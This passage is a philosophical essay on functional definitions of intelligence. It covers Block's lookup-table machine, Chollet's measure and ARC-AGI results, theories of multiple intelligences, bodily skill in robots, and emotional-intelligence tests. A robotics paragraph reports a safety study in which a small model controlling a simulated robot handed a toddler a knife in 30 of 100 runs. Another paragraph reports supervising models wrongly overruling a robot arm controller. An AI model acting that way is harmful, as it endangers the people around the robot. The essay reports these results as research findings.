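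A definition can also include limits on storage and time. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, held that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. The philosopher Daniel Dennett responded to Block with an amended definition that requires a system to reply sensibly without such an explosion. Block thinks the amendment concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. The amendment might also include a version of his machine if the system only has to postpone the explosion until the test is over. If the system has to avoid the explosion altogether, the amendment might exclude humans, since human thought may also work by postponing it.

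The amendment saves a purely functional definition if it limits a system's size and response time, but not if it bans a kind of search. Such a ban brings mechanism back in because it refers to a method, and an examiner would normally have to look inside the machine to enforce it. With only a scale and a clock, an examiner could check that a system weighs less than a tonne and answers within a minute. Kurzweil and others include similar limits on resources in their definitions, and these limits exclude Block's machine by an enormous margin.

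Block objects that exceptions made to exclude one counterexample will not exclude the next. He describes a computer that calculates the path of every particle in someone's body to work out what that person's fingers would type. It solves the same equations over and over, so the computation does not grow exponentially the longer it runs, and if it can run for an hour it can perhaps run for a decade. Block thinks this computer is arguably not intelligent, since it is doing physics and not philosophy, but he admits that he has not made the full case. It is much less obvious that the simulation lacks intelligence than that the list of conversations does, and a functional definition that counts the simulation as intelligent is hardly absurd.

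Another reply is that the intelligence belongs to whoever wrote the table. Block agrees, and gives the example of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so the brilliance of his chess is theirs. But if engineers build general methods of learning and problem-solving into a machine, Block says, its intelligence is its own, just as people's intelligence is their own even though their parents helped to produce it.

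Crediting the authors does not keep the definition functional, even though it only redraws the system under examination to include them. An examiner who sees only the answers cannot tell whether someone composed them in advance, so applying the reply requires knowing the system's history. The reply also relies on mechanism, because authorship does not explain Block's own verdict. He says the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by a cosmic accident, with no authors, because its processing would still be of the most elementary kind.

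*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a journal article written in reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processes. If that is right, a functional definition needs only a better choice of performances. A list of replies written last year would be wrong about this morning's news or the cup that the interrogator has just knocked over. Block answers that ignorance of current events is not stupidity, and that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years. For the cup, he extends the machine to a robot. He argues that senses can distinguish only finitely many inputs in a given time, so programmers could in principle list every sequence of sights and sounds as well. The robot's list would have far more than 10^1500 entries, and the dispute returns to whether an impossible machine can refute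 a definition.

Block also uses "intelligence" in a narrower sense than many of his opponents do. He means having thought or reason, and he sets aside the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Someone who uses a functional definition only to rank systems can therefore accept his conclusion and say that the machine ranks high but does not think. But a high rank then no longer implies that a system thinks, which most people take it to imply.

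### Skill and the efficiency of learning

Real systems can substitute preparation for understanding without covering every possible case. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. A high score may then reflect the developers' effort and be a poor guide to how the system would handle an unfamiliar task.

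In 1968 Marvin Minsky defined AI as the science of making machines do "tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans". Chollet thinks this focus on tasks led the field to build systems that perform them without intelligence. Inferring intelligence from performance is sound for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn much else. A chess program may have acquired its skill in some other way. Chollet concludes that the only task that demonstrates intelligence is acquiring a broad range of new skills.

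The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever a machine learned to do something clever, critics said it wasn't thinking. Chollet replies that her complaint confuses a process with its product. Programmers show intelligence in creating a chess program, and the program is the product of that intelligence.

The complaint is a little unfair to Minsky, because his sentence defines a field of engineering, not intelligence. Chollet grants that skill is the right measure when people only want the system to do a particular task. A hospital that needs a program to schedule beds, for example, has no reason to care how quickly the program could learn chess.

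In words, Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. In symbols, slightly simplified, it is

I = average over tasks T of [ ω_T × θ_T × Σ P_C × GD / (P + E) ]

- T is a task within the chosen range.
- θ_T (theta) is the level of skill that counts as good enough at the task.
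- ω_T (omega) is a weight for the task's importance, which the examiner chooses.
- C is a curriculum, meaning a particular course of training. The sum covers every curriculum that brings the system up to the required skill, and P_C is the probability of that curriculum.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, or how far a solution that fits the training cases falls short of solving the whole task.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already contained before training.
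- E is experience, the relevant information that the system received during training.

Suppose two trainee nurses both reach the required standard at giving children bad news, with a single curriculum, weights of 1, a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.2. Each nurse's score is the generalisation difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. One needs experience of 0.2 and scores 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. The other needs 0.6 and scores 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. The faster learner scores twice as high, although their skill is the same. A table that contained the whole solution from the start would have priors of 1, so it could not score above 1 even if all its answers were correct. It would score 0 on any task missing from the table, because no training could bring it up to standard.

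Chollet measures GD, P and E by the lengths of the shortest programs that solve the task. No method can find the length of the shortest program in every case, so nobody can calculate these quantities or Legg and Hutter's score exactly.

Although learning, like skill, is something a system does well or badly, Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficiency of learning is not purely functional. It doesn't depend on how a system processes information, but it does depend on what was inside the system before the test began, which an examiner cannot determine from its responses. Block's machine, for example, stores replies for every possible hour of conversation, including hours in which the interrogator teaches it a new word game and then plays it. From outside, it would look like an excellent learner, even though it had the answers all along.

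### What the ARC-AGI results add

Chollet built a test to go with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as what an object or a small number is. The examiners keep the test puzzles hidden.

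The best entry in the 2025 public contest on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, scored 24 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later four teams passed 85 per cent and the winner reached 91.25, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2, a large commercial model from OpenAI, at 98.5 per cent on the first version and 95.8 on the second.

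The third version, from March 2026, comes closest to Chollet's definition because it measures how much experience a system needs. The player faces an unfamiliar game on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours, with no stated rules or goal. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the number taken by people new to the game. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the best verified score by a leading model at 0.51 per cent at launch and 7.78 per cent in July.

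By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The human baseline came from about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels, and on average it needed about half as many. In November GPT-6.2 reached 100 per cent.

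A stored table cannot explain these scores, because a grid of that size has about 10^4932 possible states and the designers kept the games in the main test from the public. On these games, AI systems no longer fit Chollet's 2019 description of them as brittle, hungry for data and unable to take on new tasks without help from researchers. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard without training on the test games. The entry tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ones it has ruled out, much like Ryle's soldier, who corrects his aim after each shot.

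Anyone who holds that intelligence is the efficient learning of new tasks should therefore call these models intelligent over this range of tasks. The remaining disagreement is about the range. ARC Prize does not call Astra a general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently. The games are small and deterministic, and each has a fixed goal, unlike most of what people have to learn. ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, so it did not change its standard after seeing the results. Faisal reports that it plans a fourth version for early 2027 that will require new ideas.

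The scores also capture only part of Chollet's formula. The number of actions measures E, the experience gained within the game, but nobody has measured P, the knowledge that a model brings from its training. The games require only basic knowledge, but a model may already have much more. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would need few actions, and nobody could tell why from its score alone. The score does not count computation either. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost nearly $19,000, while the human players received about $13 for each game they attempted. These models beat most people on the part of the formula that the test measures, but it is still unclear whether they are more intelligent than people by Chollet's full definition.

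The results also depend on what the examiner counts as part of the system. Astra's 99.9 per cent came from a set-up that preserved its earlier reasoning between moves and compressed long histories. When it had only the notes it chose to write for itself, its best score was 62.7 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model. The choice of set-up can even reverse a ranking. On the standard set-up, according to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2 per cent to 70.3. When each model uses its maker's own memory arrangements, GPT-6.2 leads by 100 per cent to 97.7.

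People who agree with Block will want to know how the models reach their answers, and there is some evidence. Block suggested that his machine lacked a certain "richness" of processing, which perhaps involves applying abstract principles of problem-solving and learning, though he wished he could say more about it. ARC Prize found that Astra recorded each game's objects, rules and plans in a compact notation of its own. In another set-up, it wrote small programs to model a game and checked their predictions against what happened next. This is much closer to the richness Block described than to searching a list. But notes and programs are also outputs, and ARC Prize could not see the reasoning that Astra carried from one move to the next in its best runs.

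## How one definition yields intellectual, physical, social and emotional intelligence

Anyone who accepts a functional definition of intelligence can define physical, social or emotional intelligence by changing the function. For example, "intelligent to the degree that it solves problems with words and numbers well" becomes "physically intelligent to the degree that it moves itself and other things well". For social intelligence the function is dealing with people, and for emotional intelligence it is dealing with emotions. The form of the definition stays the same, but the conditions and the standard of success must change with the function, as four possible tests show.

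| Kind | Function | Conditions | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual | Solving problems with words and numbers | Unfamiliar problems, one hour, no calculator | Share of answers that are right |
| Physical | Moving one's body and handling objects | Stairs, wet floors, full trays | Whether the tray arrives, and how much spills |
| Social | Dealing with other people | Two neighbours in a quarrel | Whether the quarrel ends, and on terms both accept |
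| Emotional | Recognising and handling emotions | A frightened patient, then an angry one | Whether the patient is calmer, and has understood the news |

The last column is harder to fill in for people than for trays. Anyone can see when a tray has hit the floor, but two neighbours may disagree about whether a mediator did well, and a patient may be calmer only because she has misunderstood. Settling these questions would still not tell an examiner what kind of thing the test measures.

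### Two things "social intelligence" can mean

"Social intelligence" could mean general intelligence applied to people, just as country driving is ordinary driving done in the country. In that case, a clever person who takes an interest in her colleagues will usually handle them well. It could also mean a distinct ability that someone can have or lack whatever their general intelligence, just as some people lack colour vision but otherwise see perfectly well.

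A functional definition does not determine which of these readings is correct. For example, four nurses at a city hospital and four at a village hospital might each take a tact test and a puzzle test, and the two groups might get the same tact marks.

| Nurse | Tact (both hospitals) | Puzzles (city) | Puzzles (village) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 85 | 45 |
| B | 70 | 65 | 85 |
| C | 50 | 45 | 25 |
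| D | 30 | 25 | 65 |

When the blank in the definition is filled with "tact", the definition ranks the nurses A, B, C, D at both hospitals, because it considers only how well they perform at being tactful. But the correlation between tact and puzzle performance is 1 in the city and 0 in the village, so only the city manager could use puzzles to hire tactful nurses.

The city's figures would not prove that tact and puzzle-solving are one ability, either. James Flynn, who documented the rise in IQ scores across generations, argues in *Towards a theory of intelligence beyond g* (2006) that correlated skills can still work independently. His examples are arithmetic and solving new problems on the spot. People who are good at one tend to be good at the other, but over the generations scores for on-the-spot problems rose steeply while arithmetic scores barely moved. If a single ability were behind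 both skills, both scores should have risen.

Counting intelligences therefore requires adding a rule to the definition. The best-known attempts to add one came from the American psychologists Edward Thorndike, Howard Gardner and Robert Sternberg.

### Thorndike's three materials

The philosopher John Dewey was using the phrase "social intelligence" by 1909 for the power to observe and understand social situations, according to *Integrating Hot and Cool Intelligences* (Schneider, Mayer and Newman, 2016). In a 1920 article in *Harper's Magazine*, Thorndike included it among three intelligences that he defined in nearly the same words. Abstract intelligence is the ability to understand and manage ideas and symbols, such as words, numbers and scientific laws. Mechanical intelligence is the ability to learn to understand and manage things, such as a knife, a boat or a mowing machine. Social intelligence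 is the ability to understand and manage people, or "to act wisely in human relations".

The definition keeps "understand and manage" from one domain to the next and changes only the object of the verbs. Thorndike counted intelligences by the kind of material a person has to deal with, and he got three because he sorted the material into three groups. He could have counted more by splitting people into children and adults, or things into tools and weather.

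Thorndike believed that the three were distinct. His example was the best mechanic in a factory, who may fail as a foreman for lack of social intelligence. Such failures happen, but the mechanic may also fail because he has never managed anyone or doesn't want to, so the example doesn't settle whether the three are distinct. Schneider and colleagues note that Thorndike hardly took the idea beyond argument and hypothesis, and the first tests of social intelligence were hard to distinguish from tests of verbal ability.

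### Gardner's criteria

Gardner put forward a much more demanding rule in *Frames of Mind* (1983). By itself, his definition of an intelligence would admit almost any ability to solve problems or create products that a culture values, so Gardner also asked whether a candidate met a set of further criteria. In the list on Fandom's psychology wiki they are:

- brain damage can isolate the ability, by destroying it alone or sparing it alone
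- it has a place in evolutionary history
- it has core operations, such as telling pitches apart in the case of music
- people can encode it in symbols, as they do with numerals or musical notation
- it develops along a distinct path from beginner to expert
- there are savants, prodigies and other exceptional people who have it to an unusual degree
- experimental psychology and mental test scores support it

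Gardner found that eight abilities met the criteria well enough: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic, naturalistic (recognising and classifying plants, animals and other natural things), interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences*, a later summary he wrote with Davis, Christodoulou and others, calls them "relatively autonomous", which commits him to the view that each is a distinct ability. He did not require an ability to meet every criterion, and he conceded that choosing an intelligence was more like an artistic judgement than a scientific assessment.

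Most of Gardner's criteria concern brains, evolution and childhood development, which a functional definition sets aside, rather than how well people perform. He needed this evidence about mechanisms and origins to determine how many intelligences there are, because his definition covers only what an intelligence is for.

Some cases fit the criterion of brain damage well. Some patients with damage to the left side of the brain develop apraxia, which impairs skilled movement but can leave language and strength intact. Such a patient can understand a request to wave goodbye, and her arm is strong enough, but she can't make the gesture when asked. The evidence is less clear for dealing with people. In 1985 the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man who still scored far above average on IQ tests after surgeons had removed a tumour from the front of his brain. After the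 surgery, he lost his savings in a business venture and went through two divorces. It is hard to say whether he had lost his understanding of people or his ability to make decisions of any kind.

Even clear cases of isolated damage are compatible with both readings. A person could lose skilled movement through local damage even if a general factor influenced how skilled everyone was before any injury. Such damage shows that an ability depends partly on something specific to it, but it may also depend on factors it shares with other abilities.

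### The test of Gardner's scheme

Gardner's criterion of support from mental tests is the easiest to check. Beth Visser did so first in a thesis and then in a 2006 article with Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon. If the intelligences are autonomous, a person's score in one domain should predict little about their score in another. For *Beyond g*, Visser gave 200 people two tests for each of the eight domains, a separate measure of general cognitive ability, a personality inventory and questionnaires on which they rated their own abilities.

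The tests correlated positively with one another, and factor analysis produced a large general factor. Every test of a purely cognitive ability correlated significantly with the separate measure of general ability. A test of mathematical reasoning and, more surprisingly, a classification task from the naturalistic domain were most strongly related to the general factor. The musical tests, the bodily-kinesthetic tests and one of the intrapersonal tests did not correlate significantly with general ability.

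With 200 people, a correlation has to reach about .14 to be significant at the usual threshold. A test that just missed that threshold could still have a true correlation with general ability as high as about .27, which would account for about 7 per cent of the differences in scores. So Visser's result rules out a strong link between general ability and these bodily and musical tests, but not a weak one.

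According to Riot IQ's *The g Factor vs. Gardner's Multiple Intelligences*, the 2006 article concluded that each of Gardner's domains is a blend of g, other cognitive abilities and, in some cases, non-cognitive factors such as personality. Riot IQ sells IQ tests, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the thesis results also support it.

Critics had raised the positive correlations before, and Gardner had responded in a passage quoted in Riot IQ's *Are There Multiple Intelligences in the Human Mind?* He argued that nearly all tests require language and logic, whatever they are supposed to measure, so people who are good at those two things also do well on tests of musical or spatial ability. Visser partly met this objection by including nonverbal tests in most domains. The naturalistic result still lends the objection some support. Sorting items into classes at a desk is a reasoning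 task, and somebody who could tell forty warblers apart by their song might be no better at it than anyone else.

Gardner's independence claim thus fails for most of the abilities that people readily call intelligent. It holds up best for musical and bodily abilities, which many people wouldn't call intelligence. Critics can't fairly count both findings against him, because rejecting interpersonal intelligence for correlating with g, and bodily intelligence for not correlating with it, makes it nearly impossible for any ability to qualify as a separate intelligence. An ability can still correlate with g and be distinguishable from it, as the broad abilities of the CHC model are. Whether this is true of emotional and social abilities depends on the scores for those abilities in particular.

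### Sternberg's successful intelligence

Sternberg divided intelligence by what people do with their thinking. Schneider and colleagues describe his theory as having an analytical, a creative and a practical part, with social intelligence as one side of the practical part. People use all three to reach goals they have set within a particular culture, which Sternberg calls successful intelligence. To do so, they must know themselves well enough to build on their strengths and make up for their weaknesses, and know others well enough to adapt to an environment, change it, or leave for a better one.

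Sternberg therefore includes social and emotional skill throughout his theory, whereas Thorndike and Gardner treated it as a separate category. He also defines success by the person's own goals, not by an examiner's view of a good answer, as on an IQ test. By this standard, a student who gives up a degree to run a bakery, and runs it well, is succeeding.

Macmillan's *Theories of Multiple Intelligences*, a textbook unit, describes tests of creative and practical thinking that Sternberg and his collaborators developed with support from the College Board, which runs the SAT. One item tests creativity by asking for a caption to an untitled cartoon, and another tests practical thinking by asking how to get a large bed up a winding staircase. If the practical test predicts something that analytical tests miss, that favours a distinct practical ability. Otherwise, practical intelligence may just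 be general intelligence applied to practical problems.

### Skill with the body

A person can answer Sternberg's question about the bed while sitting down, but getting a bed up a staircase also requires keeping a grip, feeling the weight shift and stepping backwards without looking. Gardner calls this kind of ability bodily-kinesthetic intelligence. Its core operations are controlling one's own movements and handling objects skilfully, and his examples include dancers, ballplayers and craftsmen.

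The CHC model also includes such skill. Schneider and colleagues group motor abilities with perceptual ones, such as visual and auditory processing, which Raymond Cattell called "provincial powers". Theorists posit these abilities because each has its own regions of the cortex. Like most of Gardner's criteria, this reason is based on mechanism. In 2009 the psychologist Kevin McGrew listed the narrow abilities within the broad psychomotor ability, including finger dexterity, aiming, a steady hand, balance and static strength, which is the force a person can exert on a heavy object.

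The CHC model is a classification of abilities, so McGrew could list strength without calling it a form of intelligence. But if the blank in a functional definition is filled with "moving heavy objects", strength counts as a form of intelligence, and a forklift truck has more of it than any human.

If the definition required skill to involve knowledge, it might count a dancer as intelligent but not a forklift. Philosophers disagree about whether bodily skill involves knowledge. Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. On his view, knowing how to ride a bicycle is an ability that can't be reduced to knowing facts about bicycles.

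The case of Henry Molaison, known for decades as H.M., seems to support him. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, which left him unable to form new memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, which is very awkward at first. Over three days he made fewer and fewer mistakes, although each day he had no memory of having tried before, so he had gained a skill without gaining any fact he could report.

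Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued against Ryle in 2001 that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same grammar as "Hannah knows where to find a newspaper", and knowing where to find a newspaper is knowing a fact. They say Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle when she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. They also point out that a master pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play, so the knowledge cannot be the same as the ability.

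The obvious difficulty is that someone could watch a cyclist, know that this is a way to ride, and still fall off immediately. Stanley and Williamson reply that the rider has to grasp the fact in a practical way. Critics suspect that grasping it "in a practical way" just means having the skill.

Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer reexamined the case of H.M. in 2013. They observed that someone had to tell him at every session what the task was, and that he could not have shown his skill without the instructions. They argue that a skill combines knowledge of what to do with motor acuity, their term for the steadiness and precision that come with practice, and that H.M. improved only in acuity.

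A functional definition can stay neutral on what H.M.'s improvement consisted of, because he traced the star better by the third day regardless. The question matters to people who believe that intelligence requires knowledge. If Stanley and Krakauer are right, a tennis player's shot selection and timing partly display knowledge, and so could count as intelligent, while the steadiness of her wrist does not. Ryle would have resisted this division, since he thought the intelligence of a performance lay in how the person carried it out.

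Language models that control robots illustrate the two parts on a small scale. A report by the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn (2026) on RoboColiseum, a simulated contest for robot controllers, describes a model that recognised a cooking pot but gripped it very awkwardly. After a prompt to grip the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands, so in this case it had lacked only one fact. However, the contest's four language models all did worse at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves than a controller trained specifically for robots, although they easily beat it at following instructions and understanding space.

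### Who gets the credit when a robot succeeds

Roboticists use "physical intelligence" in two different senses. Some mean software that can cope with the physical world, which Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) call "physical AI" in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*. The company Physical Intelligence builds general-purpose robot controllers of this kind. Others, such as the engineer Metin Sitti in 2021, mean intelligence that designers build into the body through its shape and materials. In 1990 Tad McGeer described a two-legged machine that could walk down a gentle slope with no motor or computer, because its legs swung like pendulums. If the function is walking down gentle slopes, McGeer's machine performs it well without thinking. It would not count as intelligent if it had to walk in a wider range of conditions, such as on stairs or with a pebble in the way.

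Most robots have both a controller and a body, so it is hard to say whether a good score reflects the controller, the body or both. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, tested general-purpose language models as controllers of a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, which has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The tasks had exact standards for passing. In the coffee task, for instance, the robot had to pour at least 150 ml of water through the filter and spill no more than 5 per cent.

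OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, in 41. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a given tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. In 90 attempts at the dishwasher, across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

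Some tasks divide neatly into thinking and doing. In the chess task, the robot has to find a checkmate in one move, which any chess program can do instantly, and then pick up the piece, put it on the right square and let go. The division is harder to see in walking. Researchers at Anthropic had tried older models on the same type of humanoid a few months before. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports that controlling the joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models could issue fewer than one every two seconds. Even when the researchers paused the simulation to let the models think, none of them got the robot to stand up from a collapsed position. Models made progress with the humanoid only when they gave general directions to a separate, pretrained controller that handled the physics. To the extent that such a controller keeps a robot on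 its feet, it should get the credit for the walking.

Changing one part of a system and keeping the rest shows how much that part contributes. Artificial Analysis changed the model and kept the body and the tasks, so the difference between 61 and 43 successes is due to the models. Berman and colleagues kept the model and changed its connection to the robot. One model's success rate on kitchen tasks with a robot arm rose from 6 to 32 per cent once it had a cursor that gave the identity and distance of the object it pointed at. That increase is due to the connection, and it is proportionally larger than the difference between the models.

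Berman and colleagues also tested a dedicated arm controller alone and with a language model supervising it. On 40 familiar tasks, the controller did better alone than with any of the supervisors, some of which overruled it when they shouldn't have. On three new tasks that the controller could not do at all, the strongest models made some progress. A planner can therefore make a good controller perform worse on routine work and better on unfamiliar work, so Astra's 61 can't be divided into a part that comes from the planner and a part that comes from the rest.

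The laundry result is ambiguous for the same reason. All the models failed, but they all used the same simulated hands. Having a person operate the robot through the same controls would help to settle whether the problem was the models. If she could fill the washing machine, it would be the models, and if she couldn't, it would be the hands or the controls.

Robots also provide evidence on whether physical intelligence is general intelligence applied to bodies. Playground, a company that ranks robot controllers, found in November 2026 that general-purpose language models ranked first and second, ahead of every system designed for robots. The ranking is evidence that it is, at least in machines, because the leading models were not specialized for movement. By the measure in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best controller improved more than ninefold in three months,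 compared with 2.4-fold in the previous year, although most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

Competence in words does not transfer smoothly to physical action. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested Claude models on everyday situations, first in text and then with a simulated robot to control. The models almost always behaved sensibly in text. With the robot, they often misread their surroundings, and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers chose situations likely to cause failures, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, but the results show that a system can describe the right action and still fail to recognize when to take it.

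### Money, strength and charisma

If a better body raises an agent's score, so do many other advantages not usually considered intelligence. MichaelA's online post *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* raises this objection to Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A gift of a billion dollars would greatly increase that ability without making the recipient any cleverer. The post also lists physical strength, attractiveness, charisma and influential friends as examples.

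A commenter replied that the objection confuses having power in one environment with being able to do well in many, because having a billion dollars is a fact about the state of the world. Legg and Hutter's measure places the same agent in every possible environment, and the agent takes only its way of reasoning into each one. Even if it had the money, that wouldn't help it guess how many coins will land heads.

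MichaelA replies that Legg and Hutter wrote "a wide range" of environments, not all of them, and that a billion dollars would have helped almost anyone in any job or country between 1900 and 2020. Knowing when each American president was born and died is useful in far fewer situations, yet people usually count factual knowledge as part of intelligence. MichaelA adds that even if money belongs to the environment, strength and charisma seem to belong to the person. In humans, strength, charisma and intelligence are all ultimately facts about the body, so it's not obvious why strength should be treated differently from intelligence.

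The commenter then clarified that Legg and Hutter's measure evaluates algorithms. One algorithm can be more charismatic than another, in the sense that it has social skills built in or learns them easily, but it makes no sense to call an algorithm physically stronger. MichaelA agreed that the definition works if agents are modelled this way, but said that Legg and Hutter's informal definition, like several others they collected, doesn't mention this way of modelling them.

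Both of them seem to be right. Legg and Hutter's formula defines the agent as a rule for choosing actions, while their one-sentence definition leaves open what the agent is. Under the formula, the strong man and the weak man are the same agent if they would choose the same actions after the same experiences. Chen similarly held that a person is no more intelligent inside a powerful robot than outside it. The formula still covers some physical intelligence, because muscles are part of the environment but the rule for when to tense them is part of the agent. It therefore includes coordination but not strength.

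MichaelA distinguishes instead between choosing plans and carrying them out. Intelligence helps an agent find plans that suit its values and carry them out, while wealth, strength and charisma mostly help with carrying them out. A person who wants to do good and becomes more knowledgeable may discover that she has been pursuing the wrong project, whereas a billion dollars may only help her get further with it. MichaelA thinks the distinction matters because making a well-meaning person more intelligent tends to correct her mistakes, while making her richer can magnify them.

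Thorndike's "understand and manage" covers both choosing an action and carrying it out. Counting only the choice as intelligence changes what each domain includes. Physical intelligence then excludes strength, as MichaelA intends, but also H.M.'s steadier hand, and a dancer has only as much of it as she has choices to make. How much intelligence this leaves her depends on where choosing stops. A tennis player decides to play a drop shot, and in the last few hundredths of a second her wrist adjusts to a gust of wind. If that adjustment counts as choosing, much bodily skill is intelligent.

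Charisma raises the same difficulty, and MichaelA and the commenter disagree about it. The commenter thinks an algorithm with good social skills is charismatic and scores higher for it, while MichaelA treats charisma as a resource like money. A nurse who sees that her patient is frightened and decides to sit down before she speaks is choosing a plan. Her warm voice helps her carry it out, but on MichaelA's view the voice would not count toward her intelligence. She also lowers her voice when he flinches, perhaps without deciding to, and that is harder to classify.

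## What counts as a correct answer on a test of emotional intelligence

A nurse who lowers her voice when a patient flinches may be showing emotional intelligence. To find out how much she has, an examiner would have to give other nurses the same problem and mark each response, which requires some view of which responses are right. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1990s about where the right answers for emotions should come from, a difficulty that doesn't arise in arithmetic.

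### Emotional skill and emotional character

The American psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed emotional intelligence as a subject of research in 1990, and later built tests of it with David Caruso. Their ability model defines it as skill at solving problems about emotions. *The Ability Model of Emotional Intelligence* (Mayer, Caruso and Salovey, 2016) divides the skill into four areas: perceiving emotions accurately, using them to help thinking, understanding them, and managing them in oneself and others. The team's current test is the second edition of the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, or MSCEIT 2. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) describes its question types, four of which appear below with invented examples.

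| Area | Type of question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving emotions | Name the emotion that a face expresses in a short video | A man's mouth tightens as he reads a letter. Is he angry, sad or disgusted? |
| Using emotions in thought | Given a mood, pick the task that the person will do well | Ana feels slightly gloomy. Should she check a contract for errors or think up names for a café? |
| Understanding emotions | Say how a feeling will probably change after an event | A late train has frustrated Ben, and now the next one is late too. What does he feel? |
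| Managing emotions | Pick the response most likely to bring about a stated emotional result | Cara's friend is crying after an argument. Which of four remarks would best calm her? |

A mixed model adds traits such as optimism, motivation or sociability to these abilities. Such models spread after 1995, when Daniel Goleman's best-seller *Emotional Intelligence* made the phrase famous. In *Measures of Emotional Intelligence*, Wilhelm (2005) describes the psychologist Reuven Bar-On's version as having 15 components under five headings, one of which is general mood.

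The difference matters to a functional definition because a trait has no standard of success. People can be more or less optimistic, but optimism isn't a problem they solve well or badly, and a very optimistic nurse may be slow to notice that a patient is getting worse. Hughes and Evans (2018), in *Putting ‘Emotional Intelligences’ in Their Place*, argue that some mixed models also have no clear boundary. They cite a definition under which people are emotionally competent when they show self-awareness, self-management, social awareness and social skills often enough, and at the right moments, to be effective. Almost any behaviour could count, so Hughes and Evans recommend abandoning these models.

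Bar-On's test is a questionnaire in which people describe themselves, and self-description is a poor guide to skill. When Mayer and colleagues gave 3,000 people the MSCEIT 2, they also had them rate statements such as "I am an expert at reading other people's emotions". The ratings correlated −.07 with performance on the test. According to Wilhelm, self-ratings of more familiar mental abilities usually correlate between .20 and .50 with test scores. The Canadian company MHS sells both the MSCEIT and the current edition of Bar-On's questionnaire, the EQ-i 2.0. In *Appendix A* to the questionnaire's manual, MHS reports correlations close to zero between the EQ-i 2.0 and most MSCEIT scores, and treats them as support for the questionnaire's validity.

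If the questionnaires and the ability tests both measured emotional intelligence, their scores should correlate at least moderately. Wilhelm concludes that the questionnaires should drop the word "intelligence". This is reasonable, since reporting that one is good with feelings is not a performance an examiner could mark. Only the ability tests contain problems with right and wrong answers, so only they need a way to determine which answers are right.

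### What a smile could mean

Suppose a test shows a photograph of a smiling woman and asks how much happiness her face expresses. "Expresses" could refer to what she felt when the photographer took the picture, what she wanted others to believe she felt, or what most people would think she felt. These usually coincide, but if she forced the smile, the correct answer depends on which meaning of "expresses" is used.

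When a test asks what a woman in a picture is feeling, a functional definition has to specify whether the correct answer is what she feels or what most people think she feels. If the function is finding out what other people feel, the correct answer is what she feels, however hard that is to discover. If the function is predicting how a picture will strike people, as an advertiser might want to do, a survey gives the correct answer and her own feelings are irrelevant.

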